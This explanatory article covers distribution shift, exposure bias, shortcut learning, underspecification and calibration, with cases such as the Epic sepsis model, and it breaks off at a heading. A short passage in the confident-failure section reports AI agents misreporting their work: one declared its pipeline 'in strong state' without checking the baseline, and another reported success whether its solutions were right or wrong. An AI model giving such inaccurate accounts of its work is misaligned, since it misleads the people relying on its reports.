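# Distribution shift and exposure bias as causes of confident failure in deployed learned systems

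## What are distribution shift, exposure bias and confident failure?

In machine learning, developers build software by adjusting a general-purpose model until its outputs match a set of examples, rather than by writing out rules. People then use the model on other data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. *Exposure bias* is a related mismatch in systems that produce long outputs piece by piece. During training, these systems continue sequences that somebody else wrote, but in use they have to continue their own. Either problem can lead to *confident failure*, an error that a system assigns a high probability or acts on without a check or a refusal. Such errors tend to do more harm than those made with low confidence, because they give people no reason to check the output.

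### Fitting a model to a sample

Training starts from a list of examples, each pairing an input x (a photograph, say) with the right answer y ("cat"). The model is a function f with adjustable numbers inside it, and a loss function l measures how bad the output f(x) is when the right answer is y. Training changes the numbers, a little at a time, to bring down the average loss over the n examples:

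(1/n) Σᵢ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. Developers want to minimise the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population the examples come from. Nobody can collect the whole population, so developers minimise the empirical risk instead, which the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes as a practical strategy for getting close to that aim.

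A low average error on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model can nearly memorise them. Developers therefore hold back part of the sample and test the finished model on it. If the model gets 97% of 10,000 held-back photographs right, it should get about 97% of further photographs right, provided that they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of input, in the same proportions, with the same right answers. This condition is called the same-distribution assumption. The textbook's example is a cat detector inside a smart cat door, which the maker ships to a customer's home and never updates. Whether the detector is still 97% accurate there depends on what approaches the door, which the test score doesn't measure.

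Nobody can guarantee that a classifier will work on both its training data and later data without assuming something about how the two are related. For example, if the pictures stayed the same but every label flipped, so that the right answer for each cat became "dog", someone who saw only the new pictures could not detect the change.

### How data can shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular answer. It splits into two factors:

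P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is given the input. Each of the main types of shift replaces one factor and keeps the other. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out this notation in a table. Q stands for whatever is new in deployment.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the input features, or covariates, changes from P(x) to Q(x), while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier might learn cats and dogs from photographs and then be given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training set had no pictures like it. The textbook also describes a case from its authors' own experience, in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students.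 A classifier could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Those differences would not separate the sick from the healthy among real patients.

Covariate shift leaves the correct answers unchanged, so it would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every possible input. It harms real models because they only approximate P(y|x), and training corrects the approximation only where there are examples. If deployment merely makes some familiar inputs more common, developers can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x) to recover the average loss under deployment. For an input with P(x) = 0, the weight is infinite and the method fails, since reweighting cannot replace examples that nobody collected.

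*Label shift* is defined by splitting the same joint distribution the other way, as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y), which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also gives. The frequency of the answers changes from P(y) to Q(y), but each answer still produces the same distribution of inputs. Diseases and symptoms are the standard example. Suppose a model learns from a winter clinic where half the patients have flu. Nine in ten flu patients have a fever, as do one in ten of the others, so a patient with a fever has a 90% probability of flu. In summer only one patient in a hundred has flu. Flu causes fever as often as before, but only about 8% of patients with a fever now have flu, and a model that hasn't been updated still gives 90%.

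In that example P(y|x) changed too, but only because flu became rarer. In *concept shift*, the relationship between input and label itself changes, so P(x) P(y|x) becomes P(x) Q(y|x). For example, Americans use different words for a soft drink in different regions, so the correct label for a picture of the same bottle can differ between states. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness similarly change over time.

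Actual changes are seldom this pure. A hospital that opens a children's ward gets new kinds of patient and new rates of disease on the same day. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, insufficient for common tasks, and it analyses a type of shift that contains both. (The literature also has a thicket of synonyms: population drift for covariate shift, and prior probability shift or target shift for label shift.)

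### Calibration

The flu model's trouble in summer lies in its 90% as much as in its diagnosis. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 95% confidence. On familiar data, 95 are right, so the model is calibrated. After a distribution shift, the model still gives each answer 95% confidence, but only 60 are right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

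Real models give answers at many levels of confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence there. If 80 of the 100 answers carry 95% confidence and 48 of those are right, while the other 20 carry 60% and 12 of those are right, the first bin has a gap of 0.35, the second has none, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28.

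The number takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. Good calibration also does not guarantee good answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of "yes". It is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Calibration also depends on the same assumption as accuracy. Guo and colleagues state that the correction methods they test assume training, validation and test data come from one distribution, so a model calibrated on winter data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated in summer.

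### What counts as a confident failure

Confident failure and miscalibration are related but different. Even the calibrated model above was wrong 5 times in 100 at 95% confidence. Each of those errors was a confident failure, but a user who took the 95% at face value would have expected about that many. After the shift, the model is wrong 40 times in 100 while still reporting 95% confidence, so the same user would still expect only about 5 errors.

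The definition is easy to apply to a classifier, which computes a probability for every possible class. A confident failure occurs when it assigns a high probability to a wrong class, with the threshold for "high" set by convention.

Confidence is harder to identify in text generators because it can appear in several places. A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, and it can also state its confidence in words if a user asks. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats these as partly independent readouts of the model's internal state, so one can be high while the other is not. Often an answer comes with no confidence number at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different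 wrong dates in three attempts. These failures count as confident because the model gave an exact date each time when it could have answered "I don't know".

Researchers who ask a model to state its confidence as a number have to choose a cut-off for what counts as confident. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) sets it at 80 out of 100 for a small language model that runs on the user's device, and finds that 67.9% of the model's factual answers were both wrong and confident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six frontier models as financial analysts with a folder of synthetic documents, and used a measure that needs no cut-off. It is the share of all answers that were wrong and that the model chose to give before its search budget ran out. When the relevant documents were buried among irrelevant ones, this share ranged from 5.7% to 32.5% across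 the models. An audit of the grading program found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to how answers were graded, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Sánchez also reports that the models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, so asking them for a number would not have helped much.

An agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results of its actions. Its confidence shows in its forecasts and, perhaps more clearly, in what it does next. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then gave each proposed repair to an agent built on the same model and asked for the probability that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's repairs succeeded 22% of the time, but the average estimate was 77%. Across all three models and all the ways of asking,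 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 0.3. Random error alone should have produced a more even balance of overestimates and underestimates.

A system that acts without checking its results can fail confidently even if it never outputs a probability. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, one agent noted "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method's average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had launched jobs and changed code but had not compared the results with the baseline. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that reported success almost every time, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong.

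### Exposure bias

Most systems that write text are autoregressive models: they produce a sequence one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. The pieces are usually tokens (words or parts of words), but the principle is the same for whole words. The probability of a sequence of T words is a product of one-step probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) · P(w₂|w₁) · P(w₃|w₁, w₂) · … · P(w_T|w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

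This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. Training adjusts the model to raise this product for sentences that people wrote, which means raising the probability of each true word given the true words before it. This method is called *teacher forcing* because the model always gets the true beginning of the sentence, or prefix, even when it would have written something else. In use there is no true sentence, so the model appends each word it picks to its input and predicts the next word from the result.

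Suppose the training sentence is "I took a long walk", and the model has a slight flaw that makes it prefer "an" after "I took".

| Step | Teacher forcing: input | Teacher forcing: target | Free generation: input | Free generation: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | I | (start) | I |
| 2 | I | took | I | took |
| 3 | I took | a | I took | **an** |
| 4 | I took a | long | I took **an** | **hour** |
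| 5 | I took a long | walk | I took **an hour** | walk |

Under teacher forcing, the flaw adds some loss at step 3, but the input at step 4 is still "I took a". In free generation, the "an" stays in the input. "Hour" fits after it and "long" doesn't, so the result is "I took an hour walk", which is bad English and means something different from "I took a long walk". Each word after the mistake is a reasonable continuation of the words before it.

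Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias because training exposes the model only to the data and never to its own predictions. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that one early mistake can carry the model into states it never met in training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes the same problem in present-day language models fine-tuned on example answers, which get no practice in recovering from their own errors because training resets them to the true prefix. *VA-π* (2025) addresses the same mismatch in models that generate images token by token.

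Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation* that teacher forcing, which trains a model on true prefixes, follows directly from the chain rule when the goal is to make the observed sentences as probable as possible. He regards exposure bias as a failure to generalise. Researchers still dispute how much harm it does.

Exposure bias is a form of covariate shift, in the terms used above. The inputs are prefixes, which come from human writers in training and from the model in use, while what counts as a sensible continuation of any given prefix stays the same. A cat classifier would receive cartoons however accurate it was, whereas exposure bias depends on the model's own errors. If a model reproduced the distribution of human text exactly, its prefixes would have that same distribution and there would be no shift. The first word of an output is unaffected, but later words are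 conditioned on any earlier mistakes, so errors may grow with length.

A test on held-out human sentences can miss exposure bias, even if the sentences come from the right distribution, when it supplies the true prefix at each step as training does. But developers can produce the shifted inputs at any time by letting the model write, whereas they cannot sample next year's patients in advance.

Some shifts fall between the two. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender bases decisions on footwear, all applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. The lender's system caused this shift through the applicants' response, and the shift changed P(y|x) as well as P(x). Agents can face all these kinds of shift at once, because their input at each step includes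 their own earlier statements, the results of their actions, and changes in the world that they didn't cause.

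## Why does narrow training make a system fail in new conditions?

Many rules can fit the same training examples, and the examples alone aren't enough to determine which rules will work elsewhere. A model may learn a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Several rules may also have the same test score, and which one the model learns may be more or less arbitrary, a problem known as underspecification. Even a model that learns the right rule can become outdated as conditions change after its training data were collected.

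### Shortcuts

As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have classified them by any of three features: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that the researchers intended it to use shape. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once position no longer predicted the answer.

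Most photographs of cows show grass, so an image classifier can do well by detecting grass, and then it misses a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs rarely helps, because cows graze on grass and most of the new photographs will show it too. Geirhos and colleagues list reasons why networks tend to rely on the easier feature. The most common loss function provides little signal for further learning once a network has a simple predictor, and the usual training algorithms favour simple functions.

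Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose a disease from scans, and half of its patients have the disease. The scanner in the ward for serious cases leaves a small mark on its images, and this mark matches the diagnosis on 95% of the training scans. The disease also produces a visible sign in the tissue, but the sign matches the diagnosis on only 85% of the scans, because some early cases don't show it and some healthy tissue resembles it. Training therefore favors the mark, even though at a second hospital the mark has nothing to do with who is ill.

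| Feature the model uses | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner mark | 95% | 50% |
| True sign | 85% | 85% |

A developer who tests both models on held-out scans from the first hospital will choose the one that uses the mark, because it scores ten points higher. Giving one model both features doesn't solve the problem. If the two features err independently, the most accurate rule at the first hospital is to follow the mark whenever they disagree, which gives the same diagnoses as using the mark alone.

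Adding scans from the second hospital helps only if there are enough of them. If they make up a share q of the training set, the mark gives the correct answer on a fraction 0.95 − 0.45q of all the scans, and the sign does so on 0.85. The mark therefore remains the better single rule until q passes about 22%. Even then, a model that can recognise which hospital a scan came from could use the mark at the first hospital and the sign at the second, without learning whether to trust the mark at a third hospital.

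A neural network can easily recognise which hospital a scan came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on scans from the first two, then tested it on new scans from those two and on scans from Indiana. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the two hospitals it had trained on and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

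Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so knowing the hospital was already a large part of the answer. A ranking that ignored the images entirely and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. When the researchers trained a network to name the hospital instead of the disease, it was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from both places. (Geirhos and colleagues mention a hospital's metal token, visible on the scan, as one possible clue.)

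To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

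The score of 0.931 was arguably misleading even before the network was tested in Indiana. When tested on each home hospital separately, where identifying the hospital is no help, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from losing an advantage that would never have helped a doctor, who already knows which hospital she works in. The Indiana score is also imprecise, since only 39 of the scans there showed pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the hospitals as a cause of the drop.

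### Underspecification

The scanner mark predicted the answer better than the true sign in training, so a developer who wanted a model that used the sign would have had to accept a lower test score. In the stars and moons example, shape and position both predicted the answer perfectly, so a model that used either one would get the same test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores on held-back data. Which model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values.

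Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in the random seed used to train them. On ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

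D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They made 100 versions of a classifier, based on the language model BERT, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. In the training data, sentences that share many words tend to follow from each other, so a classifier can often answer correctly from word overlap alone. On harder tests, including one where word overlap no longer gave the right answer, the versions' scores usually varied much more, and their standard test scores were mostly poor predictors of which versions would do well.

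The same researchers trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared two versions and found that their calibration was nearly identical on each of the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different on a fifth type absent from training. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could have bought either version and could not have used the usual test results to tell them apart.

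Underspecification is in one respect the easier problem to fix. If some of the equally accurate models use the right features, a developer can choose one of them without losing accuracy, but needs a further test to identify it. One such test is to change a single feature of an input and see whether the output changes. For the scanner, the developer could add the mark to a healthy patient's image and check whether the diagnosis changes, but only if someone already suspects that the mark matters.

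### Training data that stop at one date

A model's parameters stay fixed after training unless someone trains it again. A language model trained on text from before an election can't have learned who won, so unless it gets the result from another source, such as a web search, it can answer only from text that names the old officeholder. This can happen even if the model learned no shortcut, because its answer was correct when the data were collected. A test on held-out text from the same period would have confirmed that answer.

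D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients, collected between 2011 and 2015. Hospitals diagnose the condition from creatinine levels in the blood. Most patients have these measured in a routine morning test, while patients who need closer watching often have extra tests at other hours. The hour of a test is therefore related to a patient's risk, but only because of how the hospital organises its work. A new rota could make the model less accurate even if the patients and the disease stayed the same. How heavily a model relies on such signals is again underspecified, so two models with similar test scores might differ considerably in how well they stay accurate over time.

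The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a fixed model in a changing set of hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released it in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

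*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients, missed 67% of those with sepsis, and was right in only 12% of its alerts. That is roughly 6,900 hospitalizations with an alert, of which about 840 involved sepsis, and about 1,700 with sepsis but no alert.

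Not all of this gap is due to a change in patients. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the model was partly failing at a task it wasn't developed for. Its use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this feature can raise a model's score without giving anyone an earlier warning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs at other hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

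Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions running side by side on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the same score still meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

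All four health systems had adjusted the new version to their own patients before using it, so the study can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of local data. The new version's alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would inflate its measured performance. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, seven years after its release.

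### Language models and agents

These mechanisms also affect language models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles about transforming strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training had covered. The models did well on similar puzzles but much worse when the kind of transformation, the length of the problem or the format of the prompt changed. Sometimes they wrote plausible steps and still reached a wrong answer. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a narrow training set to write steps that look like reasoning without learning a general procedure. It is weaker evidence about the largest current models, whose training covers far more.

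Agents can also learn a good deal about one environment that is useless in the next. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The researchers used five text-based environments, covering online shopping, question answering with a search engine, crafting items in a game, household chores and moving around a grid. They trained the model in one environment at a time and then tested it in all five. For the larger model, scores out of 100 changed as follows:

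| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (search) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training improved performance by an average of 3.4 points in an unfamiliar environment, compared with about 41 in the familiar one. Harder tasks within the same environment were much less of a problem. A model trained only on the easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on the hard ones.

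BabyAI, the grid world, gives the agent a list of the available actions at every step, and the other environments don't. After training there, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping tasks fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list, which makes the list a shortcut much like the scanner mark. By contrast, training on search raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both tasks reward a well-chosen query. Whether training in one environment helps in another therefore depends on what the two share, and a developer may not know that in advance.

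Training on a mixture of all five environments gave consistently good results across them. This helps a developer who can list the environments an agent will meet, but it works mostly by making those environments familiar, and the results don't show how the agent would perform in a sixth.

### How far broader training helps

However, models that do better in familiar conditions usually do better in new ones too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of familiar and shifted test sets, including new collections of everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. In many of these pairs, accuracy on the shifted data rose almost linearly with accuracy on the familiar data. If this held everywhere, developers could make models more robust just by improving their ordinary test scores.

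Broad pretraining, in which a model first learns from a very large and varied collection, provides more evidence that narrow training contributes to failure in new conditions. Alongside their 50 ordinary classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues tested BiT, a larger model pretrained on roughly 300 million images. BiT beat the ordinary classifiers by about 10 points on ImageNet (86.2% against 75.9%), by 26 points on ObjectNet (52.0% against 25.9%), which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and by 36 points on the heavily pixelated photographs. Because BiT was also bigger, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. Zech's X-ray results offer some support too. The network trained on two hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on just one of them scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the margins of error overlap.

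However, the pattern does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found it much weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set. It also does not predict how models that are equally good on familiar data will differ on new data. Thirty copies of BiT, with the same pretraining but different random seeds in the final stage, had almost identical ImageNet scores, but on photographs with altered contrast the standard deviation of their scores was about 1.9 points, roughly twenty times as large as on ImageNet. The pattern can also reverse when a shortcut is the best predictor in training. In the scanner mark example, the model that scores ten points higher at the first hospital scores 35 points lower at the second. The same reversal occurred in a real system, the agent trained in BabyAI, which gained 22 points at home and lost 18 in the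 shop.

A large training set doesn't guarantee that a model will work in new conditions either. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, cite a classifier for animals in wildlife camera images, trained on over 3 million pictures from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on pictures like those in its training set, but its accuracy was as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. They argue that most, if not all, measures of how well a model will transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses, and that the only true test of a model for a given deployment is on data from that deployment.

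Their article is an opinion piece built on selected cases, and the camera result dates from 2020 and is the worst figure in its range. The general claim looks too strong given the correlations that Miller and colleagues found, but those correlations mostly help with choosing between models. A hospital that has already chosen one needs to know how accurate it will be on its own patients, so the advice to test locally seems right. A small test can be enough. If the second hospital had labelled 100 of its own scans, the model that relied on the scanner mark would have got about 50 of them right, give or take 10, which is clearly below 95%.

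## Why does a system stay confident when conditions change?

The scanner-mark model would report 95% confidence on every scan at the second hospital but be right on only half of them. The 95% is a frequency learned from the training data, and nothing updates it when the hospital changes. Even without a shortcut, many classifiers become more confident as inputs get less familiar, and the way developers train and grade language models encourages confident guesses in familiar conditions too.

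### Distance from the boundary

A classifier first computes a score s for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring class depends only on the gap g between the scores and equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the gap is zero and the classifier gives each class 50%.

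Suppose a simple classifier separates cats from dogs using a few body measurements, and the gap between its cat and dog scores is half of the animal's distance from the boundary between the two classes.

| Distance from the boundary | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

A classifier that tells cats from dogs may become more confident the further an animal's measurements are from the boundary between the two. This rule could work well if all the cats and dogs in the training set were within 4 units of the boundary, because animals near it are hard to tell apart and those further away are easier. But a horse's measurements might put it 20 units out on the dog side, five times as far as any animal in the training set. The classifier would then call it a dog with more than 99.99% confidence. It can't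 give a low probability to both "cat" and "dog", because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs would need some estimate of P(x), how often similar inputs occurred in training, to recognise that a horse is unfamiliar. A standard classifier estimates only P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, and it extrapolates this estimate for the horse from cats and dogs.

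*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of a common kind of neural network doesn't level off far from the data, even though neural networks have more complicated boundaries. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

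Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx crosses some borders between regions, but there are only finitely many of them, so eventually it stays in one region for good. From then on, the gap between any two scores changes in proportion to α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one score pulls away from the others without limit. For almost every x, therefore:

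maxₖ pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem assumes that no region has two classes with identical linear parts, and Hein and colleagues consider an exception hard to imagine in a normally trained network. They also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute scores from an input's closeness to the training examples, become less confident far from the data. All the scores fade towards zero, and the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the design of ReLU networks, and other classifiers can avoid it.

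This proves that distance from the training data can itself cause high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. But pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph cannot be multiplied by an arbitrarily large number, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also does not specify in general how far an input must be from the training data to produce high confidence, and many real shifts are modest.

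### Calibration before and after a shift

Neural networks can be overconfident even without distribution shift. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, using test photographs from the same distribution as the training set. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

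One explanation is the loss function, which for one example is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. So a network that already gets almost all its training examples right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. It makes more mistakes on new photographs, so that confidence is too high for them. In one of Guo's training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have wanted to continue training, although the probabilities were getting worse.

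Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, *temperature scaling*, worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. It divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes the corrected confidence as

maxⱼ [softmax(f(x)/T)]ⱼ

where f(x) is the list of scores. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-back examples. If the score gap is 4, a two-class model has 98% confidence, and T = 2 reduces this to 88%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model gives the same answers as before.

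Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T, which the developer fits to one set of data. In the cats and dogs example, T = 2 would lower the confidence at distance 20 from 99.995% to 99.3%, but an animal at distance 40 would get 99.995% again. Hein and colleagues point out that this is why temperature scaling can't detect inputs far from the training data.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested less extreme shifts. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. They then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blurring, at five levels of intensity. The distortions didn't change the correct labels, so this was covariate shift. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low under mild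 distortion but rose significantly as the distortion grew.

Ovadia and colleagues changed the inputs while keeping the trained classifier and the right answers fixed, so the shift caused the loss of calibration. This makes their experiment better evidence than a single test of an overconfident model. They also gave images that were not digits to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tested still produced high-confidence predictions.

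Of the methods Ovadia compared, ensembles had the lowest calibration error on the more heavily distorted photographs. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that start training from different random values. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters gave no benefit at medium and high levels of distortion, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' lower error.

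Underspecification may explain why averaging networks' predictions helps, since networks that agree on familiar inputs can disagree on unfamiliar ones. If one network is 99% confident that an odd photograph shows a cat and another is 99% confident that it shows a dog, the average is about 50% for each. But averaging can't help when all the networks learned the same shortcut, because they will all confidently make the same mistake.

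Findings on large pretrained language models have been more encouraging than those on the classifiers of 2017 to 2019, at least for familiar kinds of question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a plot from OpenAI in which GPT-4, after pretraining alone, is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

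Kalai's paper also explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Real text falls in this set with frequency p(A), and the model's own output does so with frequency p̂(A). The mismatch is

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

Suppose p̂(A) is too high. Then the average loss would fall if the model slightly reduced the probability of every text in A and shared out the difference among the rest. Training makes changes that reduce the loss, and a large network can easily make one this simple, so δ should be small when training ends. (This is a weaker condition than a low expected calibration error, because it concerns only one threshold.)

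Guo's networks minimised the same kind of loss and still became overconfident. They trained on the same photographs hundreds of times, so they had plenty of opportunity to overfit. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text far fewer times, which may be why the argument works better for them. In any case, the argument concerns text like the training data. A good result on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model would stay calibrated on questions unlike those it learned from, and neither source reports a test like Ovadia's, which increased the shift step by step.

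### Why language models guess

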